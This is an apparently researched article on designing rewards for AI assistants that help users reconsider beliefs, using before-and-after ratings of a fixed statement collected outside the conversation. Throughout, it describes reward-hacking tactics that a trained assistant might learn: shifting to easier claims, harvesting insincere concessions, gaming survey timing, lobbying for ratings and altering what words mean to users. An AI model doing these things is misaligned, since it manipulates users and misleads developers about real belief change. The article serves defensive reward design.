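# Measuring belief change on a fixed statement outside the rewarded conversation

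## Why agreement inside a conversation is a poor reward

An AI assistant can help a person reconsider a belief, for instance by raising evidence the person has not met or by testing the reasons behind the belief. To train the assistant to do this better, a developer needs a measure of success. The simplest is to count a success when the user says something like "you've changed my mind" during the conversation. A more laborious measure is to ask the user to rate their agreement with the same written statement before and after the conversation, through a channel the assistant does not control, and to score the conversation by the difference between the two ratings. This takes time and some users drop out, but the way training works gives developers a reason to use it anyway.

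### How an assistant learns from a reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces a reply or a whole conversation, and a scoring procedure gives that text a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make text like the high-scoring text more likely and text like the low-scoring text less likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times.

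The developer's purpose affects training only through the reward score. If one reply gets its reward by making a good argument and another gets the same reward by wearing the user down, the algorithm reinforces both equally. If wearing people down works more often, the model will drift towards it. This requires no intent on the part of the developer, the model or anyone else.

Researchers have already run this loop with persuasion as the target. In *ToMAP* (2025), a persuader model talks to a second language model that plays the listener. The reward comes from a difference in agreement scores:

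S(Y, H₂ₖ, Q) − S(Y, H₂ₖ₋₂, Q)

Here Y is the listener, Q is the claim at issue, H₂ₖ is the conversation up to turn 2k, and S is a score for the listener's agreement with Q at that point. If agreement rises over an exchange, the persuader gets a positive reward. Training also penalizes the persuader for moving far from the original model, which limits how much it changes but does not determine the direction of the change.

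Such training works, at least on simulated listeners. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes a small model (3 billion parameters) that became significantly more persuasive after reinforcement learning against a single listener model. It also became more persuasive to two listener models from other developers, so it had learned more than the quirks of one listener. It was still less persuasive than much larger frontier models.

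A trainer can directly measure a simulated listener's agreement with claim Q after every turn, using the same wording each time. With a human user, the developer must either ask or infer agreement from what the user happens to say, and inferring it causes problems.

### One conversation, two faults

In an invented example, a user rates the statement "Rent caps reduce the number of homes to let within ten years" at 30 on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). The user then asks an assistant to test this view.

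The assistant describes a cap that holds rents below the cost of upkeep and makes no exception for new buildings, then asks whether some landlords might sell up under such a scheme. The user agrees that "some badly designed rent caps reduce supply". A grader (a person or another model) reads the transcript and records a changed mind because the user began as a sceptic and ended in agreement, and the assistant is rewarded for it.

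The user's beliefs may well not have changed. Someone who rates the original statement 30 out of 100 doubts that rent caps in general shrink the rental market, but can consistently believe that a few bad schemes do, and may have thought so for years. An hour later, they might rate the original statement 30 again.

In the new claim, "rent caps" became "some badly designed rent caps", "the number of homes to let" became "supply", and the ten-year limit disappeared. These changes make the claim much easier to accept. This is *statement shifting*, which means replacing the disputed proposition with an easier one and counting agreement with it as a change of mind.

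The other fault is that the grader accepted concessions as evidence. A *concession* is something a user says in the conversation that sounds like a change of mind. People also concede for other reasons, such as being polite, being tired, or wanting to get on to the next topic. An assistant rewarded for concessions will learn to get users to make them. *Concession harvesting* is steering a user into making concessions because they are rewarded, whether or not the user's belief has changed.

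The rent-cap conversation contains both statement shifting and harvesting, so the two are easy to confuse, but either can occur alone. Suppose the user had always believed that no rent cap anywhere could reduce supply, and the assistant's example persuaded them otherwise. Their agreement is sincere and new, but it is agreement to the wrong statement, and a grader who counts it as movement on the original statement has been misled by statement shifting alone. Now suppose the assistant keeps to the original wording and presses the point four times, until the user types "fine, rent caps reduce the number of homes to let within ten years". The wording has not shifted, but the assistant has harvested a concession from a user whose rating may still be 30.

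The distinction matters because fixing one fault leaves the other in place. A stricter grader, who accepts only agreement to the original wording, would catch the shift from "rent caps" to "some badly designed rent caps" but still give full reward for the weary "fine". A developer could instead survey the user a week later, when politeness towards the assistant has had time to fade, but ask about whichever claim the conversation ended on. The developer would then detect many insincere concessions, but would still reward the assistant if the user sincerely agreed that some badly designed rent caps reduce supply.

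### The delta, a signal from the person persuaded

A third-party grader reading a transcript has to guess at the user's state of mind. An alternative is to let the user declare the change, as the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView has done for years. On the forum, which has almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing enough to reconsider or modify their stance answers it with a *delta*, the Greek letter that stands for change in mathematics.

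The forum's rules, as quoted in The Next Web (2019), require an explanation of the change along with the delta symbol. A moderator commenting under Econlib's *change my view* (2015) recalled a minimum of about 200 characters for the explanation. A program called DeltaBot tallies the deltas and keeps a leaderboard. A delta is a good signal compared with others from inside a conversation, because it takes a little effort and comes from the one person who knows whether the view changed.

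Researchers therefore use the delta to measure persuasion. *I understand your perspective* (2026) treats it as the sign of a successful change of opinion, and draws on a public collection of 20,626 posts and about 1.26 million comments from the forum. *Can AI Change Your View?*, a field experiment that posted AI-written comments on the forum without telling its members beforehand, defines a comment's "persuasive rate" by the deltas it received. One of the experiment's models was also fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas. This fine-tuning imitates successful examples and is not reinforcement learning, but like reinforcement learning it pushes a model towards whatever wins deltas.

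A poster can award a delta without reversing their opinion. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) asked language models to predict deltas, and its instructions set the threshold at the point where the original claim "would no longer fully represent what they believe", so a substantial adjustment is enough. *Change My View?* (2026) separates full reversals from modifications of the view, and both from cases where the poster grants a good point without fully changing their mind. A delta is either awarded or not, so it cannot distinguish these cases. The same paper argues that the delta almost certainly understates smaller shifts in belief, since a poster who has moved a little may award nothing. Deltas can therefore overstate or understate belief change.

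In one example, a thread that *Can AI Change Your View?* reproduces in condensed form, the poster believes that teachers of high-demand subjects should be paid more. One commenter replies that this would breed resentment between departments. The poster awards a delta and thanks the commenter for raising factors the poster had ignored, but does not say in the reply whether they still favour the scheme. Another commenter asks why the country should not raise pay for all teachers. The poster answers, "I agree that all teachers should get paid high enough", and awards another delta.

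But someone can want higher pay for all teachers and even higher pay for physics teachers. As in the rent-cap case, the second delta followed agreement to a neighbouring claim, and this could have happened without anyone in the thread trying to win a delta. The poster may have given up the original view as well, but we can't tell from the thread or from any reward computed from it.

A discussion site has good reason to recognise a poster who adds a caveat, since a caveat can be real intellectual progress. If deltas were used as a training reward, though, a caveat would count as much as a reversal, and caveats are usually easier to obtain. Human commenters compete for a place on a leaderboard, but a training algorithm would optimise for deltas over a vast number of conversations and would very likely find the easiest way to get them.

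### The remedy in four steps

The remedy takes the evidence of change out of the conversation.

1. *Fix the statement.* Before the conversation begins, the developer records the exact wording of the proposition at issue. This is the *fixed statement*, and every later question uses it unchanged.
2. *Ask.* The user rates the fixed statement. The rating is the *baseline answer*.
3. *Converse.* The assistant and the user talk. Whatever the user concedes along the way counts for nothing.
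4. *Ask again elsewhere.* The user rates the fixed statement once more, at once or after a delay. This *follow-up answer* arrives through a *separate channel*, meaning a way of asking that the assistant can neither write to, read nor time.

The reward then depends on the *measured change*, which is the follow-up answer minus the baseline answer. If the rent-cap user starts at 30 and later answers 32, the measured change is 2 points, however warmly the user agreed about badly designed schemes. If the later answer is 55, the measured change is 25 points, even if the user conceded nothing during the conversation.

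Fixing the statement addresses statement shifting. The assistant may still steer the conversation towards an easier claim, which is sometimes a sensible place to begin, but the user's agreement to that claim earns no reward unless their rating of the fixed statement moves too. Asking again outside the conversation addresses concession harvesting, because concessions the assistant draws out of the user no longer count towards the reward.

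The baseline question provides the starting rating to subtract from the final one, but it corrects neither fault. Without it, a user who had always rated the statement at 80 would appear to have been persuaded. One advantage of the scheme is that the conversation itself needs no new rules, so the developer does not have to list forbidden tricks or train a grader to spot them.

Measuring belief change on a fixed statement, outside the rewarded conversation, makes it harder for an assistant to score well through empty agreement. But a change in the rating is not necessarily good, because the measure doesn't capture how the assistant produced it. The assistant could have used false claims, and training on users' responses can teach a model to manipulate those users.

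### The experiment behind the remedy

Asking people the same question before and after an attempt to persuade them is a standard design in persuasion research. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) applied it to conversations with AI in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They ran three survey experiments in the United Kingdom between December 2024 and May 2025, with 19 language models and 707 political issues. The headline figure of 76,977 participants includes repeat participation across experiments, and the number of separate individuals was 42,357.

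Each participant first drew one issue at random, written as a policy. One example was that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. The participant answered three questions about the policy on scales from 0 to 100: whether they supported it, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the scoring of the "bad idea" question so a high score always meant agreement with the policy. Participants also wrote out their reasons.

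Participants then had a conversation of two to ten turns. In the main treatment group, they talked with a model instructed to persuade them to support the policy without revealing that goal. These conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Immediately afterwards, participants answered the same three questions again. They were asked to explain any change only after answering, so their explanations could not affect the ratings.

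A *control group* answered the same questions without any attempt at persuasion in between. Most of its members chatted with a model about something non-political, such as dogs or office work, and some in the first experiment read a non-political message instead. The group shows how ratings change when nobody argues for the policy. If its ratings rose by 2 points between the two rounds of questions, then 2 points of any rise in the treatment group would not be due to the arguments. The control group can be small, and in the second and third experiments it included only one participant in twenty.

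Hackenburg and colleagues compared the average final ratings of the treatment and control groups, rather than subtracting each person's first answer from the second. They used the earlier ratings to make the comparison more precise. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points, and 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed with the policy. This is encouraging for the remedy because it shows that ratings of a statement with unchanged wording can move considerably after a single conversation. The team also trained a reward model on this kind of data to predict from a transcript how far a participant's rating would move.

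Reward design can borrow this template, but the study's numbers cannot be assumed to carry over. The participants were paid survey-takers who rated what the government *should* do. The rent-cap statement predicts what *will* happen, and people may hold on to predictions more or less firmly than to policy preferences. The study also gave the model information that the remedy, a separate channel, would withhold. Participants answered the questions in a survey, but in roughly half of the persuasive conversations the model received their initial rating and written reasons to help it tailor its case.

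The largest difference is how the answers are used. Hackenburg and colleagues needed averages over hundreds or thousands of people, where one person's careless click hardly matters. A training reward is based on a single conversation with a single user. If the rent-cap user answers 30 before and 38 after, the developer has to decide how much weight to give the 8-point change without knowing how the same user would have answered after a conversation about something unrelated, such as dogs.

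## Choosing the statement and fixing its wording

The rent-cap example started from a ready-made statement. In practice a developer has to find or create one, and people's beliefs shift much more easily on some statements than on others. The developer can write a bank of statements in advance and match one to the user's question, draw one from the bank at random, or have a separate model condense the user's own view into a sentence. Researchers have tried all three with people talking to AI, though to measure persuasion rather than to compute a training reward.

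### Statements written in advance

A bank of statements can be very small. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders on ten UK policy stances fixed beforehand. Each person rated one stance before and after a text conversation about it. With only ten statements, a developer can check each one for ambiguity, test it on users and measure how its ratings change in a control group.

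The AI moved people further than the human persuaders did on every stance, but its lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points. Because results can vary this much with the statement, a developer comparing two versions of an assistant should test both on the same mix of statements.

A bank of statements may not match the questions users bring. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *The Hidden Puppet Master* by pairing questions and statements in advance. Each of their 1,035 participants picked an everyday question, rated a belief statement written for it, talked with GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and rated the statement again. For example, someone who asked whether to start investing rated the claim that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

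Some of the statements match their questions only loosely. The question "Can companies be trusted with my data?" was paired with the statement "Companies generally act in users' best interests", which is far broader. A user could become much warier of handing over data without changing their rating of that statement. Shen and colleagues worded the statements this way because they were studying models with hidden incentives and based the statements on those incentives. A developer who used the same method to compute a reward would miss real changes of mind.

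Another of their statements was "AI tools in education can be beneficial for learning". The word "can" makes this hard to deny, because one useful tool in one classroom is enough to make it true. It resembles the claim that "some badly designed rent caps reduce supply", except that here the original statement is already the easy version. Care with the later questions won't fix a statement that is too weak.

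In this study, the statement a person received explained 23.1% of the variance in baseline ratings. This matters because a statement that most people rate at 85 can gain only 15 points. With a bank of statements, the developer can find such statements in advance and drop or rewrite them.

Drawing statements at random also prevents anyone from picking the easy ones. The UK experiments with 707 political issues used this method, and over many conversations the easy and hard issues even out. But paid survey-takers will discuss whatever comes up, while a user who wants to talk about rent caps will not want to spend ten minutes on net zero. A sensible compromise is to take the topic from the user's question and draw at random from the bank's statements on that topic.

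### The user's own view in one sentence

Even a large bank will lack the exact claim that some users care about. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) faced this problem in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The standard questionnaire they used lists 15 conspiracy theories, and critics had long objected that such lists do not represent the full range of theories people believe. So the researchers asked participants to describe a theory in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after a conversation.

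Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, applied the method to breaking news. They ran one experiment in the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and another about a week after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In the first, participants described their thoughts about the event and the evidence or experiences that had shaped those thoughts. GPT-4 Turbo summarized the answers. Participants saw the summary, labeled as AI-written, and rated their confidence that it was true from 0% to 100%.

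They then answered several standard questions, which were the same for everyone. In one, they rated from 0 to 100 the claim that there was a cover-up or conspiracy surrounding the event. Half the participants then had at least five rounds of conversation with a Gemini model instructed to talk them out of their conspiracy beliefs. A quarter read a list of facts. The remaining quarter, the control group, debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions. Afterwards, everyone rated the summary and answered the standard questions again, with the wording unchanged. The second experiment followed the same plan.

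The main analyses covered the people who initially held a conspiratorial view (472 in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second) and counted anyone who quit partway as unchanged. The table shows the immediate effect of the conversation compared with the control group, in points out of 100.

| Item | Trump experiment | Kirk experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own view, as summarised | −6.95 | −7.48 |
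| "There is a cover-up or conspiracy" | −6.96 | −7.46 |

On average, ratings of the machine-written summaries moved no more than ratings of the standard items, although a summary that overstated a person's view might have been easier to move. The effects matched to within a few hundredths of a point partly by luck, since the margin of error on the second experiment's cover-up figure alone is about two points either way. Relative to the spread of baseline answers, the effects were somewhat larger for the own-words summaries (0.38 and 0.37 standard deviations, against 0.27 and 0.29 for the standard items), because people's baseline ratings of the summaries varied less.

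The 2024 study offers a rougher check. Among 303 participants whose theory closely resembled one on the standard questionnaire, the standard items showed an effect of about 12 points. The own-words statements showed an effect of almost 17 points across the whole first experiment, but that was a larger and different group of people, so the gap may have nothing to do with wording. These figures come from the original manuscript and need some caution, because a September 2026 correction to Costello, Pennycook and Rand's data archive lowered the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. The headline reduction in belief is still about 20%.

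For a training reward, the procedure also needs a step in which users confirm the summary of their view before rating it. Costello, Rabb and colleagues describe no separate step for this. If someone rates the summary 40, they may half believe it, or they may mean that it misstates their view. In the first experiment of 2024, the model got the theory wrong for 3.6% of participants, and the researchers excluded them. A developer can ask "Is this your view?", let the user correct the text, and ask for the baseline rating only once the user is satisfied. The developer then keeps the wording fixed.

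The summary should also contain a single claim. Suppose the rent-cap user writes, "Landlords always threaten to sell up and never do, so caps are fine." The summary "Landlords are bluffing, and rent caps do no harm" contains two claims, and a user who gives up only one of them has no good place to put the slider. A better summary is "Rent caps do not reduce the number of homes to let within ten years."

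This sentence reverses the original statement, so the user who rated the original 30 will probably rate this one about 70, and that rating will fall if the assistant persuades them. Statements in users' own words will usually work this way, because people describe what they already believe. The developer has to record before the conversation which direction counts as movement towards the assistant's case.

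With this method, every user has a different statement, so the developer cannot look up how a control group answered that exact sentence or tell whether a drop of 10 points on it is unusual. If users will tolerate two questions, the 2026 design is worth copying. It uses one statement in the user's own words and one standard item from a bank.

### What a change of wording can do

A classic experiment suggests that the wording should stay identical, even when another phrase would mean the same thing. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) repeated it in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*. They asked 13,163 American adults, in three samples, whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on helping the poor. Among those who saw only one version of the question, a random half read "welfare" and the others read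 "assistance to the poor". The researchers scored the answers from 0 (least support for the spending) to 1 (most support).

"Assistance to the poor" won more support in every sample. The gap was 0.202 in a sample recruited at random from US households, and 0.165 and 0.169 in two samples of volunteers from online panels. These gaps appeared although nobody had tried to change anyone's mind. Two people in five moving up by one answer option would produce a gap of 0.2.

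On a scale of 0 to 100, these gaps would be roughly 17 to 20 points, more than twice the effect of the conversations about Trump and Kirk. The comparison is loose because people answer a three-option question differently from a slider. In the same surveys, when Jordan and colleagues asked about affirmative action for women instead of racial minorities, support differed by only 0.094 or 0.095. Changing the name of anti-poverty spending therefore made a bigger difference than changing who would benefit from affirmative action.

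One reason to keep the wording fixed is that phrases that look interchangeable to the developer may not be interchangeable to the user, and it is hard to know in advance which ones will cause trouble. For example, "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" are arguably not synonyms, since "welfare" may call to mind particular programmes and political fights. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that the two versions may be about different things.

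Suppose the baseline question about rent says "rent caps" and the follow-up, rephrased by a model, says "limits on rent rises". Any difference in how the user reacts to the two phrases becomes part of the measured change and is attributed to the assistant. One version of the experiment resembles this case, because the same people answered both wordings in one survey. The gap between the wordings narrowed because asking people twice has effects of its own, but it was still between 0.110 and 0.159.

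### Who chooses, and what goes on record

Before the first turn of the conversation, the developer should save the following where the assistant cannot alter it:

- the exact text of the statement, with any definitions shown beside it
- the language, since a translation is a new wording
- the answer scale, including the labels at its ends
- the order of the questions
- the origin of the statement, which is either its number in the bank or the user's open answer together with the summary and the version of the model that wrote it
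- the direction that counts as movement towards the assistant's case

The timing of the statement matters as much as its contents, because a developer who writes it after reading the transcript will be tempted to choose whatever claim the user ended up accepting. Researchers guard against a similar temptation by registering their analyses before they collect the data, as Costello, Rabb and colleagues did for the Kirk experiment.

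The assistant must not choose the statement. If it is rewarded for belief change, it can raise its score without getting better at helping people think by picking claims that move easily, such as vague claims or claims about matters the user has barely considered. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues let elite debaters vote for the stances they expected to argue best. That was a fair way to give humans their best chance against AI, but in training, a similar choice would let the assistant exploit the reward.

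The loophole is harder to see with own-words statements. The rent-cap user might write that caps "don't shrink the market much", and the summary might read "Rent caps never cause any landlord to sell". If the user is in a hurry, they might confirm it and answer 65, then lower their rating to 20 after one counterexample. They would have given up a claim they never held, and an assistant that wrote the summaries itself would learn to exaggerate in this way.

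In the 2026 experiments, one company's model wrote the summaries and another company's model held the conversations. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo did both, which was harmless because nobody was training it on the outcome. A developer who is training on the outcome should use a separate summarising model, never update that model with the reward, and show it only what the user wrote before the conversation. If a disagreement comes up halfway through a chat, the earlier turns may already have influenced how the user describes their view, so it is safest to leave the conversation unscored.

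In the 2024 study and many of the UK conversations, the persuading model received the participant's initial rating, which the remedy withholds. The assistant needs to know the topic but not the statement's exact wording. Withholding the wording makes it harder for the assistant to aim arguments at particular words, though it can often guess them from the topic.

### Same words, different meaning

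Suppose the developer has followed all this advice. The rent-cap user rates the fixed statement at 30. The assistant then spends the whole conversation discussing the badly designed schemes from the earlier example, but never asks the user to agree to anything. At the follow-up question, the user reads "rent caps", thinks of those schemes, and answers 55.

The measured change is 25 points on identical wording, but the user's view of ordinary rent caps may not have changed at all. The user now interprets the same words as a different proposition.

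A related problem with repeated self-ratings is called *response shift*. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, a review of the idea, traces the term to a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues, who evaluated a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as *more* dogmatic afterwards, but in interviews they described the programme as beneficial. Howard and colleagues suggested that participants had changed their internal standard for what counts as dogmatic, so the two ratings were not directly comparable.

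According to *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, the definitions of response shift now in use all draw on one from 1999, in which the meaning of a self-rating can change through recalibration, reprioritization or reconceptualization.

*Recalibration* is a change in how people use the scale. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* describes a patient who rates his pain at 8 before radiotherapy and 5 afterwards. Looking back, he decides that the 8 should have been a 6, which reduces his improvement from three points to one. Similarly, a user who learns from a conversation about rent caps how rarely economic evidence is conclusive may start saving ratings above 80 for near-certainties. Their answers will then move towards the middle even though their opinion of rent caps hasn't changed.

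*Reprioritization* is a change in the weight people give to the parts of a judgement. It matters most for evaluative statements. Someone asked whether rent caps are "good for tenants" must weigh low rents against the chance of finding a flat, and an assistant can change the answer by dwelling on one of these. The change of mind may be genuine, but researchers cannot tell from the rating whether the user learned something about rents or came to care more about availability. This is a reason to prefer narrower statements, like the one about the number of homes.

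*Reconceptualization* is a change in what people take the thing itself to be, and it comes closest to the rent-cap case. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* gives the example of psychiatric patients who redefine "depression" during treatment to include bodily symptoms they had never thought of as part of it. It mentions psychoeducation (teaching patients about their condition) as one cause. An assistant that explains a topic is also teaching, and may change the user's vocabulary as a side effect.

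How often response shift occurs is hard to establish. *Response shifting* (2026) reviewed 14 health studies that looked for it through interviews and similar methods. All 14 inferred that it had happened, but 10 also noted other possible explanations. *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods* describes a theoretical dispute as well. Older accounts treated recalibration and the other components of response shift as causes of a change in meaning, whereas a more recent model treats them as the ways in which such a change comes about. On the newer view, finding that a user now reads "rent caps" differently does not show that the assistant was responsible, since something else, such as a newspaper article, might have caused the change.

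The parallel with health research is also imperfect. A patient rating pain reports something only the patient can feel, while the rent-cap user judges a claim about the world. This makes the developer's problem somewhat easier, because the developer can define the claim's terms.

Howard and colleagues proposed a different solution, the *then-test*, in which participants rate both their current and their earlier selves after the programme, so that both ratings use the same understanding of the scale. This looks unpromising for beliefs, because people are poor at remembering what they used to think. In three of their experiments, Jordan and colleagues asked participants how their view had changed since earlier in the same short survey. Among those whose answers had changed, only 39.1% described the change correctly, half reported no change, and 10.9% reported a change in the wrong direction.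 It seems better to fix the meaning before the first rating than to ask participants to recall their old answer.

### Pinning the meaning down

The first check is to print definitions with the statement, in the same words both times. "Rent caps reduce the number of homes to let within ten years" turns out to need several. Does a law that lets rents rise with inflation count as a cap? Does "reduce" mean fewer homes than today, or fewer than there would have been without the cap? In a growing city these can have opposite answers. The item might carry this note:

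> Rent caps are laws that limit what landlords may charge, including those that let rents rise with inflation or exempt new buildings. The statement is about how such a law usually affects the number of homes to let ten years after it begins, compared with the number there would have been without it.

A user who has spent the conversation hearing about extreme schemes can see from this note that the question covers mild ones too. But some users will skip the note, and a definition can move the statement away from what the user originally cared about. When the statement is in the user's own words, it is better to ask what they mean by the main term and print their answer.

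The next check is a second item that states a consequence of the first, preferably in concrete terms, such as "Ten years after a city ties rent rises to inflation and exempts new buildings, a family looking for a flat there has fewer to choose from than it would have had otherwise." Someone who has really come to think that rent caps usually shrink the market should also agree more with this statement about an ordinary case.

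A further check is to measure the change on a paraphrase that avoids the term most likely to have changed its meaning, as in "When the law limits what landlords may charge, tenants have fewer homes to choose from ten years later." Wording affects ratings, so the paraphrase may well start with a different rating from the original statement, and the check is whether the two ratings change by a similar amount.

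These invented ratings show how the checks might come out for the rent-cap user when the page has no definitions. In every case, the rating for the fixed statement rises from 30 to 55.

| What changed in the conversation | Fixed statement | Paraphrase | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's belief about rent caps | 30 → 55 | 38 → 61 | 33 → 54 |
| What "rent caps" brings to mind | 30 → 55 | 38 → 40 | 33 → 34 |
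| What any legal limit on rents brings to mind | 30 → 55 | 38 → 62 | 33 → 35 |

The last row is why both extra items are needed. If the assistant has changed only the associations of the phrase "rent caps", the user's answer to the paraphrase doesn't change, which reveals the problem. If the user now pictures a harsh scheme whenever anyone mentions limits on rent, the answers to the fixed statement and the paraphrase both change, and only the concrete case reveals the problem.

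A mismatch does not prove that the meaning changed, as the conspiracy experiments show. We might expect people who come to doubt a cover-up to trust the official explanation more. In the Kirk experiment, their trust rose by 5.13 points compared with the control group. In the Trump experiment, it rose by 2.43 points, too little to distinguish from zero, even though belief in a cover-up had fallen by about 7 points. Costello, Rabb and colleagues suggest that there was no clear official explanation to trust at the time, which would explain why the consequence item failed without any change in how participants understood the word "cover-up".

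Both extra items need a baseline answer and a follow-up, so they add four answers to the two the user already gives. A developer can save effort by putting them to a random fraction of users. The developer should also hide the items from the assistant and replace them from time to time, or training may teach the assistant to shift those answers too. A mismatch from a single user could be a careless click, so the developer should look for a pattern across thousands of conversations. If the shift on the fixed statement grows with each new version of the assistant while the shift on the paraphrase or the concrete case stays flat, the assistant is probably learning to change what the words mean to people.

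## Asking before and after, outside the conversation

Once the statement is on record, the developer needs each user to rate it twice, before and after the conversation. Training will reinforce whatever widens the gap between the two ratings, including tricks that don't change what the user believes. So it matters who asks for the ratings, when they ask, and what the assistant knows about the questions.

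### What makes a channel separate

A program should ask the questions by displaying fixed text on a separate page. If the assistant asks "How far do you agree now?", the user has to answer the same assistant that just argued with them, and the politeness behind many concessions will raise the rating too. A form from the developer won't eliminate politeness, but it prevents the assistant from phrasing the question, reacting to a low answer or asking again.

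The assistant must not see the answers during the conversation either, although training later uses them as a number attached to the finished conversation. If it could see that a user had already rated the statement at 95, training might teach it to rush conversations with such users, because their rating can rise by only 5 points. Hiding the answers takes some care because many assistants keep notes about a user between conversations, and some can open the user's email. An assistant with inbox access could read an emailed survey, remind the user about it or even fill it in, so the survey should be on a page that the assistant's tools cannot reach.

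An assistant can also influence answers it never sees, for example by telling users that a survey is coming and that a high rating would be a great help. The scheme's only rule for the conversation is therefore that it earns no reward if the assistant brings up surveys, ratings or its own training. If the user raises the matter, the assistant should be free to say truthfully that the developer surveys some users, because teaching it to deny this would be worse than letting the survey come up.

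The same rule should cover requests for a number. Suppose the assistant presses the rent-cap user to say how convinced they are, and the user types "all right, maybe 60". When the form appears, the user may enter 60 just because they remember saying it. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) lists this wish to match one's earlier answers, which it calls consistency bias, among the risks of asking people the same thing twice. Here the earlier answer would be a concession, so the reward would again encourage concession harvesting.

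If the form appears when the conversation ends, an assistant that can end the conversation can also influence the answer by choosing when the question is asked. Training would favour stopping right after the best argument, before the user has thought of a reply. The survey system should fix the time of the follow-up question before the first turn, for instance half an hour after the user's first message or at a set hour the next day.

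### Should the assistant know the statement?

The previous section advised telling the assistant the topic but not the statement's exact wording. There is a serious case against that advice, and whether to follow it depends on how well the statement captures what the user wants to know.

An assistant that knows the wording of the test statement can tailor its arguments to it. The rent-cap statement is about the number of homes and sets a limit of ten years, so the assistant can ignore what caps do for sitting tenants and why cities adopt them, and keep repeating that landlords leave the market within a decade. It might also work the statement into the conversation several times so that it looks familiar on the form. The assistant can do all this without saying anything false, but a user who wanted help thinking about rent caps will have spent ten minutes on one sentence.

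An assistant that hasn't been shown the statement's wording may never discuss its subject. Suppose a user mentions rent caps but is more worried about eviction. The conversation turns to eviction rules, and the user's rating of the statement about the number of homes stays at 30. The assistant gets zero reward for what may have been an excellent conversation. Hiding the wording also becomes less effective over time. Training reinforces the conversations that happened to address the statement, so an assistant trained on a small bank of statements will gradually learn them.

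If the statement is exactly what the user wanted to settle, an assistant that tailors its arguments to the statement is also answering the user's question, so there is little reason to hide the statement from it. Tailoring is most dangerous when the statement is only loosely related to the question. For example, Shen and colleagues paired the claim that companies generally act in users' best interests with a question about trusting companies with data. An assistant that knew the claim could earn its reward without discussing data at all. Hiding a statement written in the user's own words is nearly futile, because the user will probably type a similar sentence into the chat.

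Hackenburg and colleagues told their persuading models which policy to argue for and found an average effect of 9.4 points. An assistant that knows only the topic may well move ratings less, so these persuasion experiments don't show how large its effect would be.

A reasonable compromise is to have the user rate three statements on the topic before the conversation. The assistant receives a one-line brief, such as "The user wants to examine what rent caps do to the supply of housing." After the conversation, the survey system draws one of the three statements at random, and only that one counts towards the reward. The brief is enough to keep the assistant on the subject, and the random draw leaves it little to gain from targeting a single statement. If it learns to cover all three, it at least covers more of the topic. The drawbacks are two more baseline questions per user and some conversations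 that move the user on one statement but are scored on another.

### Why the baseline has to come first

A baseline must come before anything that might change the answer. This order is easy to get wrong when a session has several parts.

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc., all of whom had Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Each employee did one task in a pair and then another alone. The control group wrote their joint document however they liked, then had ordinary software training before the solo task. The treatment group had to follow a strict procedure for the joint document, in which partners met online, talked through the plan and had Copilot draft from the transcript. Their training before the solo task presented AI as a "thought partner".

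The researchers asked everyone the same questions about AI after the first task and again after the second. Beliefs rose more in the treatment group between the two, but this may not show that the training worked, because nobody had asked the questions before the first task, which had gone badly for that group. Of the 165 treated participants whom the researchers could classify, 77 never managed to meet their partner online and only 37 used Copilot together as intended. The group also produced fewer and worse documents.

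If trouble with the paired task had already lowered people's opinion of AI when they first answered, some of the later rise was a return to normal. After further analysis, Farach and colleagues judged that the rise probably reflected recovery from that task. They tried two statistical models of the change, but both relied on the same two measurements, so neither could make up for the lack of a measurement from before the task.

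A late baseline makes an experiment's result misleading, and in training the assistant can also exploit it. Suppose the baseline form appears after the assistant's first reply, which argues so weakly that the rent-cap user drops from 30 to 20. If the assistant then argues properly and the user finishes at 35, the measured change is 15 points, although the user has moved only 5 since arriving. Training would reinforce first replies that lower the baseline and give an assistant no credit for making its best point immediately.

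Users should therefore fill in the form before the first turn. The same problem can occur across conversations when users return, since one conversation could lower a user's rating and the next could be rewarded for restoring it. The simplest way to prevent this is to score only each user's first conversation about a given statement.

### Why not ask users whether they changed their minds?

A single question afterwards, such as "Did this conversation change your view?", would remove the need for a baseline. But people's reports of how their views changed often don't match their ratings.

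In one of the six survey-design studies in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021), 965 students gave their view of genetically modified organisms before and after reading about them, then said whether that view had changed. According to Jordan and colleagues, who re-examined the work, 58.8% said their view had stayed the same, close to the 59.5% who had given the same answer twice. But many of the students whose answers had changed were among those who reported no change. The average of such reports can therefore be accurate even when the individual reports are wrong, which matters for a reward because it depends on individual reports.

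Jordan and colleagues asked far more people the same question in three of their own experiments. As the previous section mentioned, most people whose answers had moved did not describe the movement correctly. For a reward, it is more useful to check the ratings of people who claim a change. By the researchers' counts, respondents claimed a change 7,453 times. The rating had moved in the claimed direction in 41% of those cases, had not moved in 47%, and had moved the other way in 12%.

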